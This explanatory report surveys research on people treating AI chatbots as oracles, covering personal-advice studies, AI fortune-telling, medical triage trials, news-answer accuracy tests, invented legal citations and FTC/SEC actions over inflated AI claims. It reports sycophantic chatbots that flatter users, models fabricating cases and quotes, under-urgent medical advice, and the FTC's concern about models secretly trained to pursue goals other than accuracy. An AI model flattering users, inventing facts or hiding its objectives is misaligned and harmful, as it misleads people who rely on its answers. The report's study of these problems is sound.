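These findings are all correlational, because the team didn't teach anyone about AI and then check whether they lost interest. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) also disputes one of the seven studies, which asked 401 people how often they had used five kinds of AI product. According to the reanalysis, people with low scores differed mainly in being more likely to have tried several of the less common products, which doesn't mean they are more open to AI in general.

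The American Marketing Association's summary *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) suggests that emphasising AI's magic can encourage people to adopt it but may also make them overestimate what it can do. Both effects are plausible, but the studies it summarises didn't test any advertisements.

### Genies, gods and search engines

Most Americans don't describe AI as an oracle when they choose their own words. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked a nationally representative sample to complete the sentence "AI is like…" between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted almost 12,000 answers into 20 common metaphors, including these:

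| Metaphor | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Falling |
| Assistant | 8% | Rising |
| Genie, wizard or fortune teller | 4% | No clear change |
| Teacher | 3% | Rising |
| Friend | 2% | Rising |
| God | 1% | Rising |

Only about one answer in 20 compared AI to a god or to a genie, wizard or fortune teller. One person in the genie group wrote that you can ask AI about the present or the future, as you would a fortune teller. The "god" answers are closest to the oracle framing of AI as an all-knowing authority. People who gave them trusted AI more than others did, even after the researchers controlled for age, gender, ethnicity and how much people used AI.

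The metaphor may not have created the trust. People may call ChatGPT a god because they already rely on it, and frequent use was the strongest predictor of trust in the study. Adding all 20 metaphors to the analysis explained only another 3 per cent of the variation in trust.

Over the survey period, the metaphors generally became warmer and more human rather than more exalted. The share that made AI sound human rose by 34 per cent, while the average competence score fell by 8 per cent. The survey ended before the reasoning models and mathematical results of the next two years, so the public may see AI as more competent now.

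### What a fluent answer does

A chatbot's answers may influence trust more than anything its maker says about it. Mark Steyvers and colleagues studied this in a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, "What large language models know and what people think they know". They showed people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the model's confidence, calculated from its token probabilities.

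In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who saw the models' ordinary explanations tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. The researchers call the difference between people's confidence in an answer and the model's own confidence a calibration gap. For example, if a model gives its answer a 60 per cent probability of being right and readers of its explanation put the probability at 80 per cent, the gap is 20 points. People were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' own probabilities were.

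Longer explanations made readers more confident in an answer even when the extra text didn't make it more accurate. If length also impresses the people who rate responses during post-training, developers may unintentionally train a model to sound more reliable than it is.

The gap shrank when the explanations reflected the model's actual confidence. So a chatbot can seem authoritative without any label, and people can still rely too much on a product that its company describes modestly if every answer sounds equally certain.

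### When people distrust algorithms

Tully and colleagues note that for decades people have preferred human decision-makers to algorithms, a tendency called "algorithm aversion".

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published the best-known experiments in 2015. Participants chose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, on questions such as how well business students would do. Those who had first seen the model's forecasts and how they turned out were less likely to bet on the model, even when they had seen it beat the person. They seemed to forgive human mistakes more easily than the model's.

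In a 2019 study, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people to estimate something, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then showed them advice and let them revise their answer. Everyone got the same advice, but participants who believed it came from an algorithm moved further towards it than those who believed it came from people. The researchers called this "algorithm appreciation". Forecasting experts were less willing to take the algorithm's advice, which made them less accurate.

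The two findings are compatible because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, while Dietvorst's had. People may trust an unfamiliar algorithm a lot, then lose that trust too quickly when it makes a mistake. The same thing can happen with an AI fortune teller. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026) quotes a user who felt the AI was foolish after it miscalculated their age.

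People's trust in AI also depends on the task. In Tully and colleagues' study of 26 tasks, people were more willing to leave a task to AI when it seemed objective, like analysing data, than when it seemed to depend on intuition, like choosing a romantic partner. This ought to limit AI's authority on personal questions, but many people still ask chatbots about them, perhaps because chatbots are free, private and available at any hour.

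People can trust algorithms too little as well as too much. A doctor may harm patients by ignoring a good risk model because it was wrong last week, or by following a bad one without question. If people simply became more suspicious of AI, they would be less likely to follow bad models but more likely to ignore good ones.

### Why would a computer seem like an oracle?

Keane and Tewari think oracles and chatbots get their authority partly from being opaque. In Fortune, they compare AI's inner workings to the random step in divination, because even the designers can't fully explain how a system reaches a particular answer.

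People often compare AI to oracles. Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, cites the anthropologist Christophe Lazaro, who calls AI "artificial divination" because people use algorithms, as they once used oracles, to speculate about an uncertain future.

If opacity creates authority, explaining how a model works should reduce that authority, but the evidence is mixed. People who know less about AI do find it more magical, as Keane and Tewari would expect. But the machine video, which explained next-word prediction, didn't reliably lower people's trust in the outputs, and its viewers felt more positive about language models than people who had seen no video (4.98 out of 7, against 4.48).

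Opacity alone also can't make people trust a system. Few people understand how a slot machine works, but they don't ask it for advice. A rejected borrower may find a bank's credit model mysterious and conclude that it is unfair rather than wise. Unlike traditional oracles, chatbots also give reasons, and Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident. Those reasons are generated text too and may not show how the model reached its answer, but to a reader they seem to explain it.

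In a 2020 article, Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford coined the term "enchanted determinism" for a way of talking about deep learning, the technique behind today's language models. It combines claims of superhuman accuracy with an admission that nobody can fully explain how the systems achieve it. In their account, the accuracy makes the systems look like reliable calculators that can determine what is true of a person or what will happen, and the mystery makes them look magical. Neither a slot machine, which is only mysterious, nor a pocket calculator, which is only accurate, has this combination.

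The term alludes to the sociologist Max Weber's argument that science and calculation had "disenchanted" the modern world by making everything seem explicable in principle. Deep learning is pure calculation, yet experts describe it in magical terms. One of Campolo and Crawford's examples is research that claimed to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. If people accept that such a system detects something humans can't, they may stop asking whether its categories make sense or what was in its training data. Campolo and Crawford also argue that enchantment protects developers, who can take credit for a system's successes while treating its failures as nobody's fault.

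Enchanted determinism fits the experiments better than opacity alone. It would explain why visible mistakes are so damaging, because an error removes the accuracy and leaves only the mystery. Agreement with Theta fell by 23 percentage points when it gave contradictory replies, although its workings were just as hidden as before. But Campolo and Crawford analysed how people write and talk about AI rather than running an experiment, and none of these studies varied a system's accuracy and its mystery separately to see which produced the trust.

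### The word "oracle"

None of these studies tested the effect of calling an AI an "oracle". Chen and colleagues used "machine", "tool" and "companion", and Lee and colleagues attributed their predictions to AI in general. In Cheng and colleagues' survey, people chose the words "god" and "genie" themselves. Even *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses the word to name a pattern of use, and its experiment compared talking to an AI with talking to a supposed human.

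A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could show everyone the same mix of right and wrong answers from the same system, but call the system an oracle for some people, an assistant for others and a text generator for the rest. They would count how often each group accepted the wrong answers and the right ones, because a name that made people reject everything would be no improvement. The descriptions would have to be identical except for the name, unlike those in Chen and colleagues' videos.

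Calling a system an "oracle" might give it authority, or it might lead people to expect perfection and abandon the system after one mistake, as Dietvorst's participants abandoned their statistical model. The name might also provoke people to look for mistakes, as it may have done with the visitors who tried to catch Ask Delphi making them.

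## How do people consult AI as an oracle, and what harm follows?

Many people ask AI the kind of question that people once took to an oracle, though few describe it as one. They ask, for example, whether to leave a partner or change jobs. There is good evidence that people do this, and weaker evidence that they do it more each year. Researchers know much less about whether asking AI such questions harms people. Most of the harm and error that researchers and courts have documented involves questions of fact in medicine, news and law.

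### How many people ask

Estimates of how many people turn to AI for advice depend on what counts as advice. The Conversation's *How tarot readers are using AI* (2026) cites a survey in which up to 87 per cent of generative AI users consulted it for "personal applications", a broad category that includes relationship advice and emotional support.

Health is one of the most common subjects people ask chatbots about. One in six American adults ask a chatbot for health information at least once a month, according to surveys cited in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's researchers looked at conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, more than a quarter were about health and wellness.

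*CARE-Bench* (2026) describes a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Nearly one in five were about a personal symptom or condition, and questions about symptoms were more common in the evening and at night, when doctors are hard to reach. In a 2026 survey by the health research organisation KFF, 41 per cent of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. A chatbot's answer can therefore affect whether someone sees a doctor.

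### Asking for a verdict

These figures count topics. They don't distinguish someone who asks for the pros and cons of a job offer from someone who asks whether to take it. *LLMs as Oracles*, from September 2026, tries to measure that difference. Cheng and colleagues define oracle use as treating a language model as an all-knowing authority on subjective personal questions. They divide such questions into four tasks, and for each they describe an oracle role and an alternative that leaves the judgement to the user:

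| Task | Oracle role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualizer: "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" | Deliberator: "What perspectives might different people have on setting this boundary?" |
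| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "What should my fitness goals be?" | Strategist: "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |
| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Editor: "Here is my draft, make it warmer but still firm" |

Some of these oracle roles are ordinary. Someone who asks a chatbot for a text message cancelling dinner is saving effort, and may rewrite the result. The study classifies how people word their requests and doesn't track what they do with the answers, so its "oracle use" covers much more than believing that an answer needs no checking.

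Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled the messages. Two of the researchers independently labelled 219 messages to check it, and the raw agreement was above 70 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent for guessing among the nine possible labels. This level of agreement is good enough for comparing large groups of messages, but many individual labels are debatable.

The team first analysed about 68,000 public prompts. Most came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from February 2023 to May 2024, and the rest from ThoughtTrace, a 2026 collection covering 1,058 people. Even among the WildChat prompts that the team had filtered for personal content, only 18 per cent fitted one of the eight roles, compared with 38 per cent in ThoughtTrace.

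People asked for a verdict in more than 90 per cent of their questions about feelings, motives or right and wrong. They did so in only about 45 per cent of their questions about choosing what to do, and asked for options in the rest. In ThoughtTrace, oracle use was more common among men, people under 34 and those who used AI at least once a week.

### Is oracle use rising?

People may behave differently in private, so the team also built a website where volunteers could upload their whole ChatGPT or Claude history. Fifty-two Americans donated the labels for 140,834 messages, sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of their subjective personal questions that treated the chatbot as an oracle rose over time (a correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean a perfectly steady rise). They increasingly asked the chatbot to decide or interpret things for them, and less often to set out possible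 approaches.

The rise is less certain than that correlation suggests. The first three-month period contains 82 messages from three people, while the last contains 23,714 from all 52, so the early figures mostly reflect three people's habits. As a share of all messages, oracle use rose from 7.3 to 13.0 per cent, but the correlation was only 0.42, and chance could easily explain it. The models also changed a great deal, and asking for a decision may have become more worthwhile as their answers improved.

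Before seeing their results, the volunteers ranked the roles by how often they used them. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named the one they used most. As a group, they ranked "decision-maker" fourth, but it was the most common role. They ranked "deliberator" second, but it was the second least common.

Some of this gap may come from the wording. The survey described the deliberator role as "Help me get more information to make a judgment", which could include looking up facts, but the labelling system excluded factual questions. Someone who often looked up facts before deciding could reasonably have ranked that role highly. Still, all but one of the volunteers accepted the analysis as accurate, and 35 expressed surprise. One asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?"

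Twenty-five respondents said they used AI about the right amount, 23 said they used it more than they would like, and four wanted to use it more. Nineteen said they planned to rely on it less as an oracle, though nobody has checked whether they did. Respondents' main reasons for asking AI personal questions were that it was there when they needed it (81 per cent), was quicker or easier than asking a person (65 per cent), and felt less judgemental (58 per cent).

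### What makes people ask this way?

Cheng and colleagues tested whether people's beliefs about AI encourage them to use it as an oracle. They asked 520 Americans to discuss a real decision, such as whether to ask for a raise or contact a friend they had lost touch with. Half knew they were talking to an AI. The others thought they were talking to another participant, who was actually a language model playing a person. Both groups talked to the same three models, GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

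People who knew they were talking to an AI treated it as an oracle in 20.0 per cent of their messages, compared with 11.1 per cent in the other group. The first messages are the best test of people's prior beliefs, because the partner hadn't yet replied. In those messages the shares were 29.7 and 26.4 per cent, a difference that could be chance. Much of the later difference may have come from the replies, since a model acting as an ordinary person probably sounds less like an adviser. The researchers acknowledge this problem.

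People who believed their partner was an AI also moved about as far from their original leaning as the other group did, and trusted their partner about as much. Within the AI group, people who had described AI in warmer terms beforehand were more likely to ask at least one oracle question. Warmth may encourage such questions, or people who already rely on AI may feel warmly about it.

The team then reanalysed a three-week experiment in which 1,015 people talked regularly to one of three chatbots. One was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with the user, one challenged the user, and one was balanced. Oracle messages made up 5.4 per cent of the total with the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5 per cent with the challenging one and 4.4 per cent with the balanced one.

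The difference is only about one message in a hundred, but random assignment makes it fairly good evidence that a model's behaviour affects how people use it. The chatbot that argued with people had the same effect as the sycophantic one, so flattery can't be the whole explanation. Both chatbots did take sides, however. Oracle use also rose over the three weeks with the sycophantic chatbot, mainly because people increasingly asked it for interpretations of themselves and others.

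### Answers that leave the decision to the user

If models encourage oracle use, developers may be able to reduce it. When someone asks whether to do a PhD, an oracular response, in the study's terms, advises them to do one. A response that encourages reflection or gives facts about PhD programmes leaves the decision with them.

Cheng and colleagues tried two ways to reduce oracular responses. They added a sentence to the prompt stating that the user wanted to work the matter out for themselves. Separately, they further trained smaller open models on pairs of responses, with the less oracular one marked as better. Both methods reduced oracular responses by similar amounts.

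In another version, the model had to choose the user's goal before answering. The three commercial models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose a fast answer as the user's goal in 49 to 58 per cent of cases. The small open models did so in at most 8 per cent.

These changes made the responses less oracular, but an automatic scoring model also rated them lower in quality. The team then split 198 people into two groups and showed them pairs of responses. The first group, asked only which response they preferred, picked the less oracular one 46 per cent of the time. The second group, asked to imagine that they wanted to develop their own interpretation, picked it 53 per cent of the time. This small shift suggests that many people want a direct answer even when they are supposed to be thinking for themselves. The study didn't test whether the altered models would change what users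 asked later.

A user who asks a question from the right-hand column of the table can get much of the benefit without waiting for developers. But a direct answer is sometimes better. For example, a person who can't decide how to spend a free evening loses little by letting a chatbot choose. The researchers don't try to say which questions people should answer themselves.

### Fortune-telling with chatbots

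Some people use chatbots as literal oracles. *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It* (Ling, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 Chinese users of AI fortune-telling and on 1,842 online posts and comments from March 2025. The users consulted general chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, or a specialised app called Cece. For a BaZi reading, they entered their date and hour of birth and received an interpretation. For tarot, they typed a question, shuffled and drew virtual cards, and the AI explained them.

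Most of those interviewed didn't treat the AI's reading as final. Some wanted entertainment or a "lucky food" for the day, and others wanted comfort late at night. People facing major decisions tended to be more cautious. They liked the low price and the privacy, but several found the readings bland, and one complained that she always got the advice to "stay hopeful".

Some people kept asking until they liked the answer. One business owner said he made the AI tell his fortune "again and again until I'm happy with it". Asking repeatedly almost guarantees good news. If each reading has an even chance of being encouraging, five readings will include at least one encouraging answer in 31 cases out of 32. The final answer then depends on when the person stopped asking and is not evidence about the future.

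Several users noticed that AI would answer questions that a human fortune-teller might refuse, such as those about life and death. One imagined a parent asking whether to let a doctor operate on their child, though the study doesn't report that any parent did so. But another user complained that ChatGPT had declined to tell fortunes and instead offered advice about believing in yourself.

Prock, Epstein and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretive Cultures*, interviewed 12 tarot readers in the United States, Canada and Mexico who used AI when reading cards for themselves. As in the Ram Shalaka, the draw is random and the reader has to connect it to the question. The Conversation's article by three of the same researchers describes someone considering a new career who draws the Fool, which suggests a leap into the unknown, and the Ten of Wands, which suggests burnout. The cards could mean that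 the person should leave an exhausting job, or that the next one will be just as tiring.

Three of the 12 tarot readers in Prock and colleagues' study let AI do all the interpreting before they looked at the cards themselves. One compared reading a spread unaided to "doing sudoku in [her] head". Others used AI to question their own reading. One asked ChatGPT for three interpretations and considered whether each might fit. Another always wrote an interpretation before consulting AI, for fear of losing the moment of intuition. Half of the group worried that relying on AI would weaken their intuition, but the researchers didn't test whether it had. Their sample is also unusual, because many tarot readers dislike AI and most of the online forums that replied to the team refused to advertise the study.

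### Does an ambiguous answer help people think?

Cheng and colleagues argue that traditional oracles were useful because their answers were ambiguous. People had to put their problem into words and then work out what the answer meant for them, which could help them discover what they wanted. A chatbot gives a specific, personal answer within seconds and often agrees with the user, so it can relieve the uncertainty before the person has done any of that thinking.

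The argument has some support from an experiment the researchers cite, in which people's feelings about the result of a coin flip reflected the preferences they had stated earlier. Someone who feels disappointed when the coin lands on "stay" has learned that they want to leave.

But a coin's answer is unambiguous. A coin may help people reflect because they know it has no opinion and feel free to reject the result. Delphi is also an imperfect example. The classicist Joseph Fontenrose, who catalogued its recorded responses in 1978, argued that the famous riddles were mostly legend and that the historical answers were usually plain instructions.

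A chatbot may discourage reflection mainly because it gives reasons. Reasons are harder to dismiss than a coin toss, and the earlier experiments suggest that longer explanations make people more confident in an answer. The tarot reader who asked for three interpretations found a simple remedy, because a person given three conflicting answers has to choose between them.

Nobody has yet shown that using chatbots this way makes people worse at deciding for themselves. Cheng and colleagues say they didn't measure harm, but they cite earlier experiments, by some of the same researchers, in which people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic AI became less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. This is evidence of a harmful effect, but only on what people intended to do soon afterwards. The Conversation also mentions chatbots that fed delusions or led to self-harm. These cases are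 serious, but they can't show how often such harm happens.

The other fears are about society and the long term. If millions of people take similar questions to a few AI systems, their decisions might become more alike, and the companies behind the systems could gain influence over people's values. People might also turn to their friends less, and several of the tarot readers said they now asked friends for fewer interpretations. It is unclear whether they lost anything by this, since some were glad not to "pester" their friends.

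### Medical advice

Medical questions have answers that doctors can check, so the evidence is better. Bean and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 1,298 British adults between August and October 2024. Each person read descriptions of everyday medical situations, decided what care was needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Some used one of three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or the National Health Service website.

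When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3 per cent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2 per cent of the time. They were no better at choosing care than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

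Information was lost at two points: people often left out symptoms when they described their problem, and many didn't use what the models told them. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the team read closely, the first message was incomplete, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models named a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, depending on the model, but many participants didn't include it in their final answer. A typical conversation contained about two suggested conditions. Only a third of the suggestions were correct, and participants were poor at picking the right ones.

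Small differences in wording can lead a chatbot to give dangerous advice. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o in similar words. The model correctly sent one to emergency care. The other had called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room.

People in this trial frequently ignored correct suggestions, so it is a poor warning about trusting AI too much, although it is often taken as one. It shows that a chatbot can produce the right answer and still fail to help. The patients were fictional, so nobody came to harm, and the models are now more than two years old.

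Newer systems have had mixed results. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases. The best, o1-mini, chose the right level of care 74 per cent of the time, and newer models were not better overall.

OpenAI launched a dedicated service, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the service recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 per cent of emergencies. It told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within one or two days. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change if a friend or relative in the description had played down the symptoms. This test also used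 written cases, and OpenAI has since released several newer models.

The patient-safety organisation ECRI ranked medical use of chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026, according to Science News. The ranking is an expert judgement about risk, not a count of injured patients.

There is also strong evidence that chatbots can help. Google researchers built SymptomAI, which interviews people about their symptoms and lists possible diagnoses. Breda and colleagues tested it between June 2025 and April 2026 on 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app, who described their own symptoms. Of these users, 517 already had a professional diagnosis or reported one later. SymptomAI's five suggestions were more likely to include that diagnosis than the suggestions of doctors who read the same conversation.

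The doctors couldn't ask their own questions, as they would in a normal appointment, so the comparison with them wasn't fair. A more useful finding is that versions of the system that interviewed the user were on average about 28 per cent more accurate than one that, like most chatbots, let the user lead the conversation. People in the British trial had often left out symptoms, and a system that asks questions can recover some of that information. However, Google's study measured diagnoses, not whether people then got the right care.

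### News answers

In 2025 the BBC published two tests of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. In the first, run in December 2024, journalists put 100 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and gave them access to the BBC's website. The journalists found significant problems in 51 per cent of the answers. Of the answers that cited the BBC, 19 per cent introduced factual errors, and 13 per cent of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or didn't appear in the article.

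For the second test, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union worked with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. They collected about 3,000 answers from free versions of the same four products in May and June 2025. This time 45 per cent of answers had at least one significant problem. The most common was missing or misleading sources, which affected 31 per cent of answers, while 20 per cent had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

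The 45 per cent figure doesn't mean that the journalists found nearly half the answers false. Broadcasters also compete with AI products for readers, and the products have changed a lot since mid-2025. The tests show that the answers were unreliable at the time, but they didn't measure how many people believed the errors. Many people were probably inclined to believe them, since just over a third of British adults in related BBC research said they trusted AI to produce accurate summaries.

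### Invented court cases

The harm is easier to trace in court. In March 2023 a New York lawyer suing the airline Avianca submitted a document that cited six cases that ChatGPT had invented. He had asked the chatbot whether one of them was real, and the answer was yes. He later said he had taken ChatGPT for "a super search engine". The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

The problem continued after that early model. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a claim against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 cited cases didn't exist. The client had used AI tools to help with the research, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. By November 2025 a public database run by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 cases worldwide in which courts had dealt with material invented by AI.

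Specialised software reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. When Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024, the tools gave false or wrongly supported answers to between 17 and 33 per cent of questions, even though they could search real legal databases.

The database can't show how common invented citations are, because it includes only those that somebody noticed, and nobody knows how many lawyers use AI without trouble. But the cases are unusually clear evidence of overreliance, because looking up a citation takes only a few minutes, and the people who filed these documents either didn't check or asked the chatbot instead.

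## What limits inflated claims and misplaced trust?

Courts have fined lawyers who trusted chatbots too much, and regulators have acted against companies that encouraged such trust with false claims. But the law mostly deals with what companies say about their products, and people may also trust a chatbot because its answers sound certain. Researchers have tried to reduce this trust with warnings, expressions of doubt and links to sources. Some want to replace all-purpose chatbots with a different kind of system.

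### When does a boast become deceptive?

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices. Free Press (2026), a media-policy group, explains that the agency must show a material misrepresentation or omission that was "likely to mislead customers acting reasonably". "Material" means that it would probably affect their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the claim fooled anyone. A company also needs adequate evidence for a factual claim when it makes it, so it can break the law with a claim that nobody has shown to be false.

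The FTC generally doesn't act against puffery, the legal term for vague or exaggerated praise that reasonable customers don't take literally. "The best Windows ever" is probably puffery, while "98 per cent accurate" is a testable claim. Altman's "legitimate PhD-level expert in anything" is somewhere in between, because "expert" is a loose word but a customer could reasonably take it as a promise about the quality of legal or medical answers.

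Securities law protects investors in a similar way. A false statement can be fraud if a reasonable investor would consider it important, but courts tend to dismiss claims based on vague optimism. Forecasts are harder to challenge than statements about a current product, because a failed prediction isn't necessarily a lie. Since 1995, American law has given public companies some protection for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings.

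### Four early cases

In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its first two cases about "AI washing", which here means false claims about using AI. One was against Delphia, a Toronto investment adviser (unrelated to Ask Delphi) that had claimed its AI could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". The SEC (2024) found that the firm didn't have the AI and machine-learning capabilities it claimed, so the agency didn't need to show that Delphia's predictions were bad.

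The other firm, Global Predictions of San Francisco, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts". The SEC found these claims false or misleading too. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, and neither admitted nor denied the findings.

DoNotPay, an online subscription service, advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and didn't hire lawyers to check its legal features. In a later letter, the FTC said the claim that the service worked like a human lawyer was unsubstantiated, and that two more specific claims were false or misleading. One was that DoNotPay could check a small business's website for legal violations using only the customer's email address.

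DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that the company settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The final order of January 2025 allows it to claim to perform like a real lawyer only if it has evidence to support the claim.

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found it was 53 per cent accurate on general-purpose content. Workado said on its website that the training material included blogs and Wikipedia, but Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* reports the FTC's allegation that the model had learned from abstracts of scholarly articles. Workado hadn't built the model or tested it on the marketing copy and other plain text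 that its customers usually submitted.

An AI detector can be accurate on scholarly abstracts but nearly useless on blog posts, for the same reason that a risk score from one hospital can fail at another. The FTC's final order requires Workado to have reliable evidence before making any accuracy claim, and to keep that evidence. The order didn't include a fine, but each later violation could cost up to $53,088. It is less clear how much evidence would be enough. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says that standards for AI performance claims are still developing and will probably require details of how a model was trained and tested.

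### Enforcement in 2026

The FTC has continued to bring cases over inflated AI claims under the Trump administration. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 since 2024, and seven of the latest eight concerned claims made to other businesses. In January 2026 the FTC resolved a case against Growth Cave. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026) describes this as a sign that the FTC is still interested in AI marketing despite other changes at the agency.

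The FTC then settled with Air AI in March. It had accused the start-up of misleading small businesses about how much its products would earn them. The settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but CFO Dive reports that the operators will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest.

In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. They had sold an "Active Listening" service that supposedly used AI to target advertisements based on conversations near people's phones and other devices. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, writes that, according to the FTC, the service didn't listen to anyone and the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup.

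Some executives face criminal charges over their claims about AI. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* describes the case against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, who raised more than $40 million by claiming that its AI completed purchases without human help. He allegedly claimed a success rate of 93 to 97 per cent, but prosecutors say the automation rate was "effectively zero" and that contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders. Saniger has pleaded not guilty. Earlier AI-disclosure cases ended in settlements or a guilty plea, so a trial would be the first to test how far liability for such claims extends.

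Investors can also sue on their own. They filed 15 securities class actions related to AI in 2024 and 16 in 2025, up from seven in 2023.

These cases are good evidence that a company can't safely invent a product or an accuracy figure. They are much weaker evidence about the grander slogans of the leading laboratories, whose models exist and do well on many tests. The payments are small compared with the money at stake in AI, and they come after customers have bought the product.

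### Can a wrong answer be deceptive?

In a policy statement proposed on 1 July 2026, the FTC argues that AI companies have marketed their systems as designed to give the best possible answer, so customers reasonably expect the systems to aim for accuracy. A company that secretly designs its model to pursue some other goal may therefore be deceiving its customers.

Under the proposed statement, ordinary hallucinations don't count as deception, but misrepresenting how often they happen might. A company may put another goal ahead of accuracy if it tells users clearly. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) notes that a disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't be enough, and that the disclosure must be more prominent the further the system departs from what users expect. The statement would explain how the agency intends to apply existing legal duties and would not create new ones.

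The statement's main example is a political one, in which a company trains its model to change factual answers in order to correct what the developers consider "historical injustices". The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot that developers have knowingly trained to flatter its users.

Critics disagree about how much of the FTC's proposal is sound. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, supports telling people about hidden objectives but argues that other parts depart from the agency's usual legal framework. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, want the FTC to withdraw the proposal because the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". Their objection is strongest on contested questions, where the FTC would have to decide which answer was accurate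 before accusing a company of suppressing it. It is much weaker when a company misstates its own error rate.

The FTC has also narrowed its approach. In December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews. DiResta reports that the agency no longer wanted to restrict a tool just because someone might misuse it.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

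European Union law also distinguishes boasts from factual claims. Its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading advertising but allows exaggerated statements that people aren't meant to take literally. Authorities can require a trader to produce evidence for a factual claim. British advertising rules are much the same. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court.

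In June 2025 Italy's competition authority began investigating whether DeepSeek had warned Italian users clearly enough that its chatbot could generate false information. The authority closed the case after the company promised clearer warnings. The EU's AI Act requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Systems for high-risk uses, such as assessing borrowers, must also enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

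### Do warnings work?

A warning is only useful if it makes people reject more wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and its user would get half of them right alone. The numbers here are invented:

| | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | User's final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, user accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 80 |
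| Same warning on every answer | 16 | 4 | 74 |
| Warning on doubtful answers | 8 | 12 | 82 |

In the last two rows, the user replaces 20 answers with their own, ten of which are right. Both warnings reduce overreliance, but the general one makes the user less accurate.

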